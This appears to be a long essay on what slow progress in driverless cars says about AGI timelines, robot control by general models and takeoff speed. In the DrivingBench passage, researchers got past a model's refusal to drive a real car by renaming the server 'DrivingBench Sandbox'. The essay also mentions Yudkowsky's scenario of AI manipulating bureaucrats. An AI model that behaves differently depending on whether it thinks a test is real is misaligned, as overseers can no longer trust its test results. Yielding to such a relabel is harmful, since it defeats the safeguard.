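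Their results on harm are closer to the experience with driverless cars. The newest models broke the customer-service rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common problem. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, reports the same pattern among agents generally, where most failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. An average success rate is therefore a poor measure of how safe an agent with access to a company's bank account is, just as it is for a car.

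Rabanser and colleagues agree with Christiano that reliability matters most when nobody checks an AI's work before it takes effect. Coding assistants have spread widely despite their mistakes because a person reviews what they write, but the same error rate may be unacceptable when an agent's action is final. The counter-reply therefore holds for unattended work, which includes many remote jobs, but it doesn't show that AI must be almost perfectly reliable before it can do difficult and valuable things.

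### The order in which abilities arrived

In November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's general-purpose AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproved since 1859. Nine days earlier, California had banned Waymo's cars from its freeways. By then, AI was also writing most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, while driverless taxis served only parts of some cities.

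Brooks's claim that driving is a very low bound has turned out to be wrong. If most human abilities were much harder for machines than driving, cars that could go anywhere should have arrived long before AI that could help settle one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Proofs and programs came first because computers can check them and people have written down so many examples, which made them favourable cases for AI. Slow progress in driving is therefore a poor guide to when AI will master other kinds of work.

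Some forecasts about software also failed, but by less than those about driving. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. When the date passed, sceptics called this another broken promise. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so for those companies he seems to have been wrong by a year or two.

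The superset argument is still valid for any definition of AGI that includes driving. But we can't use it to predict when AGI will arrive, because a single advance could give AI the ability to drive along with the other abilities it lacks.

The lack of a Level 5 car in 2026 is stronger evidence against AGI arriving soon if we would expect AI to learn to drive early. Take someone who gives a 50% chance to AGI by 2035. If they think driving is easy, they might put the chance of having no Level 5 car in 2026 at 10% if AGI is coming by 2035 and 70% if it is not. By Bayes' rule, seeing no such car would then cut their estimate from 50% to 12.5%. If they think driving is among the later skills, they might put those chances at 60% and 80%, and their estimate would fall only to 43%. These numbers are invented, but the order in which abilities have arrived favours the smaller change.

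Slow progress in driving supports a more modest inference, that AI is likely to need years of further work after it first looks competent wherever nobody can catch a mistake before it does harm. Forecasters who rely on test scores will therefore tend to predict dates that are too early. This applies to software as well as cars, so AI may produce remarkable research well before companies can trust it with every remote job. The number of days that agents can spend on unfamiliar work before a person has to step in would be a better measure of how close AI is to that point than the number of cities with robotaxis.

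## Whether a general AI could run robots without that engineering

On the technical reading of the argument, a general AI would need dependable narrow systems as parts, so it would depend on the years of work companies have put into driverless cars and factory robots. Alternatively, an AI able to do people's mental work could learn a robot's controls much as a new employee does. Until recently there was little evidence either way, but in 2026 general-purpose models moved robot arms, steered robot dogs and drove a car around a parking lot.

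### From remote work to robots

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that a general AI could run robots without waiting for narrow AIs to mature.

1. AGI can do every job that a person can do remotely, at a competitive cost.
2. Some of those jobs, such as mechanical engineering and animation, take real-time control, spatial reasoning, a sense of how objects will move and the ability to learn on the job.
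3. People already run machines from a distance. Operators have handled radioactive material this way since the late 1940s, and others have built structures under the sea and performed surgery.
4. An AI that can do all remote work can therefore learn to operate robots, once somebody builds them.

The third step also suggests that robots' bodies are not their main limitation. A 2025 test called Butter-Bench supports this. Language models steered a household robot on delivery tasks, and people steered the same robot from a computer in the same way. The people generally did much better, according to *LLM robots can't pass butter*, so the robot was capable of more than the models got it to do.

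Binder's argument is nearly true by definition. Steering a robot from a desk is a remote job, so a system that couldn't learn to do it would not be AGI under the first premise. But most remote work needs no quick reactions. A bookkeeper or a programmer can stop and think for a minute, and an AI could take over a large majority of such jobs and still be unable to control a moving robot arm. Binder thinks AI is unlikely to develop this way. Whether he is right depends on how much physical skill an AI gains as it learns desk work, which doesn't follow from his definition.

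### How much of the work needs hands

Binder has also estimated how much of an industrial economy's work a robot body would have to do. He used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. He replaced the human labour in them with the chips and robots he thought could do the same work, then calculated which industries would be needed in an economy whose purpose was to build more of itself. Construction, machinery and electrical equipment dominate that economy, which has almost no need for waiters, doctors or teachers.

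He then used O*NET, a US database of what people do in each job, to break the remaining occupations into activities. He weighted each activity by the number of people who perform it and sorted them by what a machine would need to take over each one.

| Kind of work | Share of tasks | What a general AI would need |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary without human workers, or possible remotely | Over half | No body |
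| Operating machines such as cars and cranes | 6% | Sensors and a link to the controls |
| Reading instruments, measuring and inspecting | 8% | Sensors, sometimes on a drone |
| Movement and manual dexterity | 33% | A robot body |

About half of the hands-on work is in factories, and 32% is outdoor work such as construction. Installation, maintenance and repair make up the other 18%, or about 6% of all the labour, and Binder considers them the hardest to automate.

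These percentages are rough, partly because another analyst might classify different activities as needing hands. A bigger problem is that they are based on counts of people instead of hours. If a mechanic spends ten minutes a day on paperwork and six hours under a machine, both activities get the same weight, so the method could badly understate manual work. A factory that automates the paperwork also still needs the mechanic. Binder did not grade the construction tasks one by one, and he says his estimate that an AGI using today's machines could not do only a few percent of tasks is a guess. The breakdown does show that running heavy industry involves a lot of record-keeping, coordination and inspection, which people tend to forget when they picture a robot replacing a worker.

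### Which costs would disappear

Much of the expense of deploying a robot or a driverless car goes on skilled mental work, which a general AI could by definition do. The rest involves physical objects, other people's decisions or the passage of time.

| Work that deployment needs today | What a general AI could do about it |
|---|---|
| Programming a robot's movements | Write, test and change the program itself |
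| Planning for jams and dropped parts | Deal with them as they happen, if it notices them |
| Adapting to a new city or building | Learn the site as a new employee would |
| Grippers, fences and sensors | Design them, but someone has to make them |
| Replacing worn parts | Diagnose the fault, but something with hands has to fix it |
| Safety certification | Prepare the evidence, but a regulator decides |
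| Crash statistics | Very little, because cars still have to drive the miles |

The savings in the first three rows could be large. Integration made up $90,000 of the $120,000 cost in the earlier factory example, and most of that would disappear if the AI could plan the job itself and needed no precise tray for the parts. Exceptions would also matter less, because a process that works 99.9% of the time is good enough for many factories if the controller can recognise and handle the other 0.1%.

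Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. Like the earlier 1,000-hour payback example, this calculation assumes free integration, full human speed and no human help. It also leaves out the cost of running the AI.

A general AI would not make a heavy robot arm stop any sooner, so the arm would need the same distance from its light curtain. It also would not reduce the 275 million miles a fleet must drive without a death to show that it matches the human benchmark. Waymo's 3,000 cars of February 2026 would need about 16 months to drive that far at their usual 190 miles a day each. A fleet of 100,000 would need 15 days, but a regulator would first have to allow that many unproven cars onto the roads.

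People get a driving licence after a short test because examiners know from long experience how drivers who pass it tend to behave. Nobody has that experience with a new AI model. If one model drove cars, forklifts and cranes, its record in one machine might be evidence of how it would perform in another, but regulators would have to work out how strong that evidence was.

### General models that program robots

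Connecting software to an unfamiliar machine is a small version of what an integrator does. In August 2025, Anthropic randomly split eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and gave each a four-legged robot. *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team allowed to use Anthropic's AI, Claude, completed seven of eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. It gained most when connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The other team had discarded the easiest way to do this after reading bad advice online, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint.

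A second *Project Fetch* report (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes how a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, did on its own. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it. Opus 4.7 also wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude.

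The last task was to make the robot fetch a beach ball by itself, and neither the teams nor Opus 4.7 managed it. The model got the robot behind the ball but could not push it back with enough control. The robot was capable of the task, since people had learned to do this with a handheld controller and a researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that worked. The comparison involves only two teams on one day and three trials of the model. The robot could also already walk, so the comparison provides evidence about programming time but little about controlling legs.

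### General models at the controls

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) examined how much depends on that ready-made walking software. They let several language models control robots in different ways, from setting the force of each motor to sending commands to a network already trained to move the robot. When the models directed a simulated arm's gripper themselves, the best completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks and some completed none. No model got a humanoid to stand up from the floor.

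The language models did far better when a vision-language-action model proposed each movement and they could accept, change or replace it. But on familiar tasks, every language model did worse supervising the robot model than the robot model did alone, partly because some overruled good proposals. Supervision helped only on three tasks that the robot model could never complete by itself, where the strongest language models sometimes succeeded.

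No model could steer a real robot dog through one loop of an office corridor. One model detected its target's reflection in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until someone stopped it. Another walked the robot into a small bin, and the robot caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres.

These tests came before GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. *VIA* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) connected Astra and other unmodified models to robots through a screen. The model receives camera images with a virtual gripper drawn over them. It moves the virtual gripper, checks the result and can correct the position repeatedly before sending it to a simple controller, which moves the real gripper there. The model then checks the camera images again and plans the next move.

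On six simulated tasks, the success rate rose from 38% with OpenAI's weakest model in the test to 73% with a stronger one and 100% with Astra. Astra reached 93% even without the virtual gripper. With a real mobile robot it had not been trained on, it succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts at jobs such as folding a towel and pulling a lamp's chain. In the one failure, it grabbed the lamp's stem, which was the same silver colour as the chain. Most tasks cost a few dollars per success, and the system was suited only to stationary objects.

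Astra also succeeds far less often when a task needs precise movement. In trials reported in 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), it put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20.

A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, did best in a test of language models controlling a simulated humanoid. Each model practised every task five times, kept its notes and code, and was then tested on ten new scenes. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano or fitting a part onto a cart. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine. A person in a virtual-reality headset has guided 1X's home humanoid through loading a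 dishwasher, so a humanoid body could probably do this job under better control.

Cost is a further obstacle. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks general models first and second in its index of robot control, ahead of every model built for robots. But in one set of tests with real robots, the best general model fully finished only one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each completed task took about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. That is $230 an hour, nearly eight times the wage in Binder's example, and at that rate the robot would never pay for itself. Playground projects that the cost could fall to $12 within a year if progress continues at the pace of the three months since September, but that is a short period to extrapolate from.

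### A chatbot drives a Corolla

In *DrivingBench*, the most direct comparison with driverless cars, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler gave four general models control of a 2022 Toyota Corolla on a course of about 130 metres, marked out with cones in a parking lot. The models received camera images and the car's speed and steering angle, and chose a direction, a speed and how long to hold them. The open-source driver-assistance system openpilot turned those choices into steering, acceleration and braking (钛媒体, *不用专门训练自动驾驶，GPT-6 Astra已经能开真车了？*, 2026).

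The car kept moving while the model was thinking, so the researchers capped its speed at 3.5 metres per second and one of them sat with a foot over the brake. Each model had up to three attempts in a single conversation and could learn from its failures. Astra got 49% of the way on its first attempt and finished on its second, in 5 minutes 22 seconds. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 45% at best, Grok 4.6 reached 11% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 6%.

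Astra averaged less than 1 mile per hour. Its successful run cost $7.74, or about $92 a mile, while a Waymo probably costs around $1 a mile. A common failure was misjudging which side of the first diagonal row of cones the lane was on, according to 商傳媒's *先進AI模型植入自駕車實測 科學家稱有望推動低速自駕發展* (2026). Waymo's cars have also driven past cones into closed lanes despite years of specialised development, so judging lanes from cones may be hard for any driver that learned mainly from images.

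General models can also bring problems that a narrow system never has. Astra at first refused to drive a real car. 新智元's *刚刚，GPT-6开真车考过了科目二！* reports that the researchers got past this by giving the server that connected it to the car a new name, "DrivingBench Sandbox". A model that drives only when a name suggests the car might not be real is hardly ready for the road, and a company would have to decide when the model may refuse before putting it in charge of anything.

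### Speed, touch and cramped places

Astra can pause for seconds before each movement, but a legged robot falls over unless something corrects its balance almost continuously. Berman and colleagues estimate that direct control in real time would take about 83 commands a second. The models they tested produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow, so the researchers paused the simulation while each model generated its command. When Astra directly controlled a four-legged robot's walking at 50 commands a second, it lasted five seconds.

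However, a general AI can write a small program that reacts quickly, then supervise it instead of sending every command itself. Several of the models that Berman and colleagues tested wrote programs that kept a simulated robot dog balanced for nearly two seconds, long enough to show that it was stable. Given four hours and a graphics processor, the best models also trained small networks to control the robot. These results are modest, but they suggest that a robot can move quickly even if the AI supervising it responds slowly.

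The need for an internet connection may last longer. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026), Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, said that Astra-like models would not take over everything in robotics. Astra is far too large to run on a robot, so the robot would probably need its own smaller model in case the connection failed. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, thought a single large model might eventually handle both reasoning and movement.

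Another objection is that skilled manual workers know things they can't put into words. Some of this knowledge may be easier to supply than it sounds. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated contest in which a model recognised a cooking pot but took hold of it awkwardly. After one sentence telling it to grip the handles, it lifted the pot properly with both hands. A general AI with a memory would need to be told this only once.

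Touch is harder to describe in words, but robots need it less often than roboticists expected. Benjie Holson, who set the household challenges described earlier, told Scientific American that he had thought inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots did both by sight alone. Sight isn't always enough, at least for a model without practice. Astra succeeded with the puzzle piece in only two of 20 attempts.

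Repairs in cramped places are the hardest case for Binder. A mechanic may have to find a connector behind a flange or loosen a bolt inside a cabinet entirely by feel, and today's grippers have almost no sense of touch. Binder concedes that automation will plausibly lag longest here. He proposes changing the equipment so that one robot pulls out a whole failed module and another repairs it on an open bench. This could work well in a new factory, but existing factories are full of machines designed for human arms, and their owners would have to keep human mechanics or replace the machines early. Robots wear out too, so a robotic workforce would add to the repair work unless its parts were easy to swap.

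### Could AI master desk work but not movement?

Skill with words does not fully carry over to controlling a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first in written scenarios and then as the controller of a simulated robot. The models almost always behaved well in writing, but often misinterpreted their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so similar rates shouldn't be expected in a home. Still, good judgment in writing is of little use if the model can't identify what the robot is carrying.

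The contest with the cooking pot had a similar result. All four general models beat the specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but lost to a specialised model at complex movements such as opening doors and pouring.

Even so, the two kinds of skill have mostly risen together, as Binder's argument predicts. Across 21 language models, Playground found a rank correlation of 0.81 between coding ability and robot control, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But GPT-6.2 Astra scored 382 points higher at robot control than its coding ability would suggest, which in Playground's system multiplies its odds of outscoring a rival by about nine. Playground believes AI companies have begun training their models specifically for robots, though it can't confirm this from public results.

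If Playground is right, somebody still has to teach a generally intelligent AI how to control movement. That would support a weak form of the claim that robotics needs its own engineering, but not the claim that every trade needs its own, because one round of training appears to have improved a single model's control of many different robots. Ilie and colleagues say that Claude's earlier gains came without any concerted effort on robotics, so training for robots may speed up an improvement that was already happening. An AI that could do nearly all desk work but never learn to run a machine looks less likely now than it did at the start of 2026.

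### Parts, data and hardware

In most of the experiments that went well, the general model relied on a narrower system. Ready-made walking software moved the robot dog's legs in Project Fetch, and openpilot worked the Corolla's pedals. These parts give the technical reading some support, but they are much simpler than the products in the argument. Openpilot needs an attentive person in the driver's seat, and the model used it to carry out commands, not to locate the road. None of the experiments required a dependable robotaxi or a profitable parcel sorter to exist first.

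Stronger models may also need fewer ready-made functions. For several years, researchers had language models write robot programs from functions that people had prepared, such as those for finding or grasping an object. *SimEX* (2026), a project at Amazon, notes that the results often depended on how carefully people had designed those functions. *CaP-X* (2026) tested this by varying how much help the models received. The models did badly without the prepared functions, but an improved system limited to basic ones matched or beat human-written programs on four of seven tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks*.

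Preset movements could even hinder Astra. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested it on a two-armed robot for the data company Toloka. Astra succeeded in 25% of attempts at a simple test when it had to choose from a list of preset movements. When it directed the arms itself using camera images, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at a harder test, compared with 30% for a conventional control program.

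Narrow products matter more as a source of hardware, recordings and safety records. The Corolla needed a $999 device that already existed for drivers who wanted automatic steering, and Astra painted the Golden Gate Bridge with an arm that cost about $150. If no one had been able to sell robots or driver-assistance systems, someone would have had to design and build them before a general AI could use them. That would have delayed the AI's work in the physical world, but it would not have prevented anyone from creating the AI.

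General models can also help produce narrow ones. Astra has turned recordings of a real robot at work into a simulation where other robots could practise, and Williams expects roboticists to use Astra widely for this. Hu and colleagues suggest having a general model perform a task many times, then training a small, fast network on the recordings. The small network would then do the job on the factory floor, where the general model would be too slow and expensive.

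## What the lag in robotics means for takeoff

A general AI that could run any robot would still have few robots to run. Factories have about 5 million conventional robots, and perhaps a few hundred humanoids do paid work. Making more takes metal, electricity and new factories, which is one reason people who accept the economic reading expect general AI to change little for years. They could be wrong if AI can have enormous effects without robots, or if the number of robots can grow much faster than driverless taxis have spread.

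### Christiano and Yudkowsky on growth

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years, growing by about 19% a year, before it ever doubles in one year. Output now grows by less than 3% a year. He gave a slow takeoff about a two-in-three chance. His reasoning, as Astral Codex Ten explains it, is that whenever somebody can build a useful thing, somebody could have built a slightly worse one a little earlier. An AI that is mediocre at improving AI should therefore come before one that is great at it, and should already be speeding up growth. A slow takeoff would give governments years of obvious warning.

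In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky predicted that growth would stay at around 5% a year until AI killed everyone. He expected AI to be able to drive before then, but thought that bureaucrats would keep the cars off the road unless the AI could also manipulate the bureaucrats. He made the same point about vaccines. Scientists could already design one in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would save almost no time. An AI that improves itself inside a data centre doesn't need a regulator's permission, which is why Yudkowsky thinks the world could end before ordinary people can buy a self-driving car.

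They also disagreed about whether a slightly worse AI would have nearly as much effect as a better one. Yudkowsky pointed out that chimpanzees have most of the human brain's design but far less than a tenth of the human impact on the world. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for making technology, whereas AI companies select their systems for usefulness and will fix any flaw that holds a product back if it is cheap to fix. This is a good reply for products on sale, but it works less well for products that customers cannot legally use or that a company keeps to itself.

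Driverless taxis have so far given both of them some support. They reached the public before superintelligence, as Christiano expected, but they have not visibly affected economic growth. At 400,000 rides a week and about $18 a ride, Waymo would take in roughly $375 million a year, or about a thousandth of 1% of US output.

The lag in robotics makes Christiano's four-year doubling less likely to come first. World output includes food, buildings, transport and nursing, so an AI confined to computers would struggle to double it in four years, however clever it was. Growth could then stay near its old trend while AI advanced rapidly, so people watching the growth figures for a warning would see none.

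### Speeding up AI research without robots

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. Researchers think of a change to a model, write the code, test it on many chips and keep it if it works. An AI can help with all of this without doing any physical work. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, adds that AI research covers a narrower range of tasks than physical work does and leaves far more written records to learn from. The loop can also run faster because a company can run millions of copies of a new model as soon as it finishes training, whereas a robot maker would need years to build millions of robots.

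METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best public evidence that this loop has started. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

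Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main measurement, an index combining scores from many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

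Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The index is also becoming less useful as models approach full marks on many of its tests. Still, the estimate surprised people who follow the subject closely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

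Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though METR agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated progress. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment of Anthropic, thinks the assessment shows that the company has already crossed that threshold.

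### Chips, power and experiments

An intelligence explosion would still need physical things, above all chips and electricity. Cotra uses a simple model to show how much they matter.

AI improves through larger training runs and through better software. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If training runs keep growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If software used to supply two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Software progress in turn depends on researchers' work and on the chips they use for experiments:

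rate of software progress ∝ √(research labour × computing for experiments)

With the same chips, researchers would have to do nine times as much work to make software progress three times as fast. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's estimate of the speed-up rises to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold. By the same formula, chips could strongly limit an explosion. If AI made researchers 100 times as productive and nobody added chips for experiments, software would improve only ten times as fast.

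METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training did not explain the acceleration, but experiments use computing too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more chips. In a model similar to Cotra's, quadrupling research labour speeds up software progress by a factor of 2.1, and quadrupling the chips as well raises that to a factor of four. Once Tadepalli allows for the extra chips, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

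If Tadepalli is right, AI research depends on the physical economy more than the 80% figure suggests. But it depends on chip plants, power stations and data centres, which people already know how to build, rather than on robots that can fold laundry. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding is hard to assess because redactions covered much of the bottleneck analysis.

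Other research may have to wait for machines. An AI might design a thousand new battery materials in a day, but somebody has to make and test them. Forethought expects progress in some technologies to speed up only after AI starts to expand the supply of laboratories and equipment.

### Forethought's three stages

Forethought calls the physical counterpart to an intelligence explosion an industrial explosion, in which automated factories build more robots and automated factories. It would begin with human workers instead of robots. They would wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch them, advise each one and reorganise whole factories based on what it learned. Forethought estimates that this first stage could raise physical output about tenfold.

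| Source of extra output | Evidence | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Average workers match the best | The best in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average | 2 |
| Average firms match the best | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average | 3 |
| Office workers take manual jobs | AI has replaced them at their desks | 2 |
| Total | | 12, rounded to 10 |

This estimate looks too high. Top firms are productive partly because they hire the best workers, so multiplying the two figures counts some of the gain twice. A worker who moves twice as fast also needs twice as much steel and may have to wait for the same lathe. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts, Binder uses lower figures. A factory at the 90th percentile makes about 50% more than the average one from the same inputs, and he thinks better management and similar changes could close only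 about a third of the gaps between factories. Still, even a doubling of output would be economically unprecedented, and it would not require reliable robots.

In the second stage, robots replace the workers. Forethought estimates in two ways how quickly the robots could then double in number, assuming AI can control a robot as well as people control their bodies. One estimate starts from all US manufacturing, which used $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment in 2022 to produce $2.6 trillion of value. If all of that value went into more buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Forethought expects better management by AI to reduce this to a year or less.

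The other estimate starts from a single humanoid robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night at twice the average pace does $240,000 worth of work a year, six times as much, so it would repay a price of $100,000 in five months. But doubling the number of robots that quickly would require new factories, which usually take a year or two to build. Allowing for construction time lengthens the doubling time to between one and two years, and removing the cost of human engineers and managers shortens it to about a year.

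Both figures are rough, and Forethought elsewhere settles on "a few years". For comparison, the most recent doubling in the number of robots worldwide took six years.

After that, growth would speed up as robots became easier to make. In the economy as a whole, costs have tended to halve with about every three doublings of production. If the time it takes to double the number of robots fell in the same way, starting at one year, there would be 8 times as many robots after 3 years, 64 times as many after 4.5 years and 512 times as many after 5.25 years. The number would become infinite at six years, so the pattern has to break before then.

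Forethought uses biology to estimate the limit on how fast machines could multiply. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so very small machines might eventually do the same. This is the weakest part of the argument. Rats show that a complicated object can copy itself quickly, but they don't show that machines could build things like power stations at that speed.

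### Binder's self-building economy

Binder reaches a similar doubling time from much more detailed data. Suppose an economy has $100 of machines and buildings. In a year they produce $70 of goods beyond the materials they use up, and $14 of that replaces what has worn out. If the other $56 becomes new machines and buildings, the economy grows at a rate of 0.56 a year. Its doubling time is

ln(2) / 0.56 ≈ 1.2 years

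A real economy cannot turn any product into any other, because a steel mill needs ore and a machine shop needs steel. Binder therefore returns to the US input-output tables, which cover about 400 industries, and adds data on the equipment each industry uses and how fast it wears out. He then finds the mix of industries that can grow fastest together if they reinvest everything. The table, from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, shows how the doubling time changes as he adds each cost.

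| Cost included | Doubling time, machines used as now | Machines running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| None: labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and chips to replace workers | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| More expensive mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Delays of 1 month for equipment, 6 for buildings | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Some output goes to consumers | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Today's economy grows so much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and because more factories would be useless without workers to staff them. Robots remove that shortage, and growth would still be fast if they were expensive. Binder assumes a price of $30,000, but if robots and computing cost ten times as much as he expects, the doubling time in the second row rises only from 1.2 years to 2.1.

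Energy is a bigger obstacle. Building enough to make the economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. With machines running day and night, an economy that relied on solar panels and batteries would take about 1.5 years to double instead of 0.9. But factories designed for robots would need no offices, lunch deliveries or payroll departments. They could also revive older methods that used more labour and less machinery. Binder estimates, with more uncertainty, that such an economy would double in four to eight months.

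None of this could start at full speed, because the United States makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the build-up, measuring the size of the economy by the output of electricity and other utilities. If half of output is reinvested, construction adds a half-year delay and machines run day and night, the economy doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3.

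If the rest of the world followed that path, growth would meet Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, even if general AI arrived overnight. Output would double over about four years before it first doubled in a single year, because factories and power stations take time to build. A slow takeoff in output would therefore not prove that AI had improved gradually.

One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* doubted that makers of the most advanced chips could double their output every year. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the capital such an economy needs, but he had not investigated the problem in detail. Another reader asked who would buy a new car every other day. Binder calculates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so demand would not run out soon. Governments might also keep buying weapons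 long after consumers had enough.

Some jobs may be hard to automate, but Binder argues that even if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone freed from the other tasks could do that one. Installation, maintenance and repair make up about 6% of the labour in his earlier breakdown, so by the same reasoning output could grow about 17-fold before mechanics ran short. But retraining bookkeepers as mechanics takes time, so the shortage would start much earlier.

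The model's most important assumption is that AI and robots can already replace all human labour when the calculation begins. Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Binder describes forecasts of slow growth as implicit forecasts that full automation will not happen. The model is a strong argument against the view that steel, ore or building delays would keep growth near 3%, but it does not test whether robots will still need a person nearby in 2045.

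### How much a head start is worth

Even if the number of capable robots doubled every year, the total would grow slowly at first if there were few of them. Ten thousand robots would pass a million in the seventh year and reach about 10 million after ten years.

| Capable robots at the start | Years to 10 million, doubling every year | Doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
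| 100,000 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| 1 million | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Early investment can therefore bring the boom forward by years. If manufacturers had already built a million suitable robots when general AI arrived, the wait would be more than six years shorter. Narrow engineering done now has this economic benefit because each supply chain for motors or grippers reduces the number of doublings left.

Early investment does not always matter more than the growth rate, though. Starting from 10,000 robots, a fleet ten times as large saves 3.3 years, while doubling twice as often saves five. The rest of the economy would also keep adding robots, because ordinary car factories and human workers can make them. Binder describes this with a simple formula:

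years until output doubles = ln(1 + g × k / s) / g

Here *g* is the growth rate of the automated sector, *k* is the capital needed for each dollar of annual output, and *s* is the share of today's output that investors put into the sector each year. Binder finds that output doubles in about five years if they invest 13%, roughly what the United States now spends on buildings and equipment, and in about twelve years if they invest 0.1%. Cutting investment by a factor of 130 makes the wait about two and a half times as long. With *k* at 3, lowering *g* from 0.6 to 0.3 nearly doubles the wait at the lower level of investment.

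A small robotics industry would delay an industrial explosion by some years, but robots that still needed costly engineering for each new job could delay it much longer, because every doubling would take more time.

### The case for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the world will soon reach the starting point of these models. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because there is a limit to how fast people and institutions can change.

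They have evidence from uses of AI where mistakes harm people. They looked at about 50 cases in which organisations predict what will happen to individuals or what they will do, such as who will commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old, partly because users need to understand how a decision was made. More complex systems can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. One widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which made its predictions look better than they were.

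Fast adoption can also give a misleading impression of how much AI has changed work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but the results implied that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown since, but trying a tool is still different from reorganising work around it. They also give little weight to exam results, because a lawyer's job is not to answer bar exam questions.

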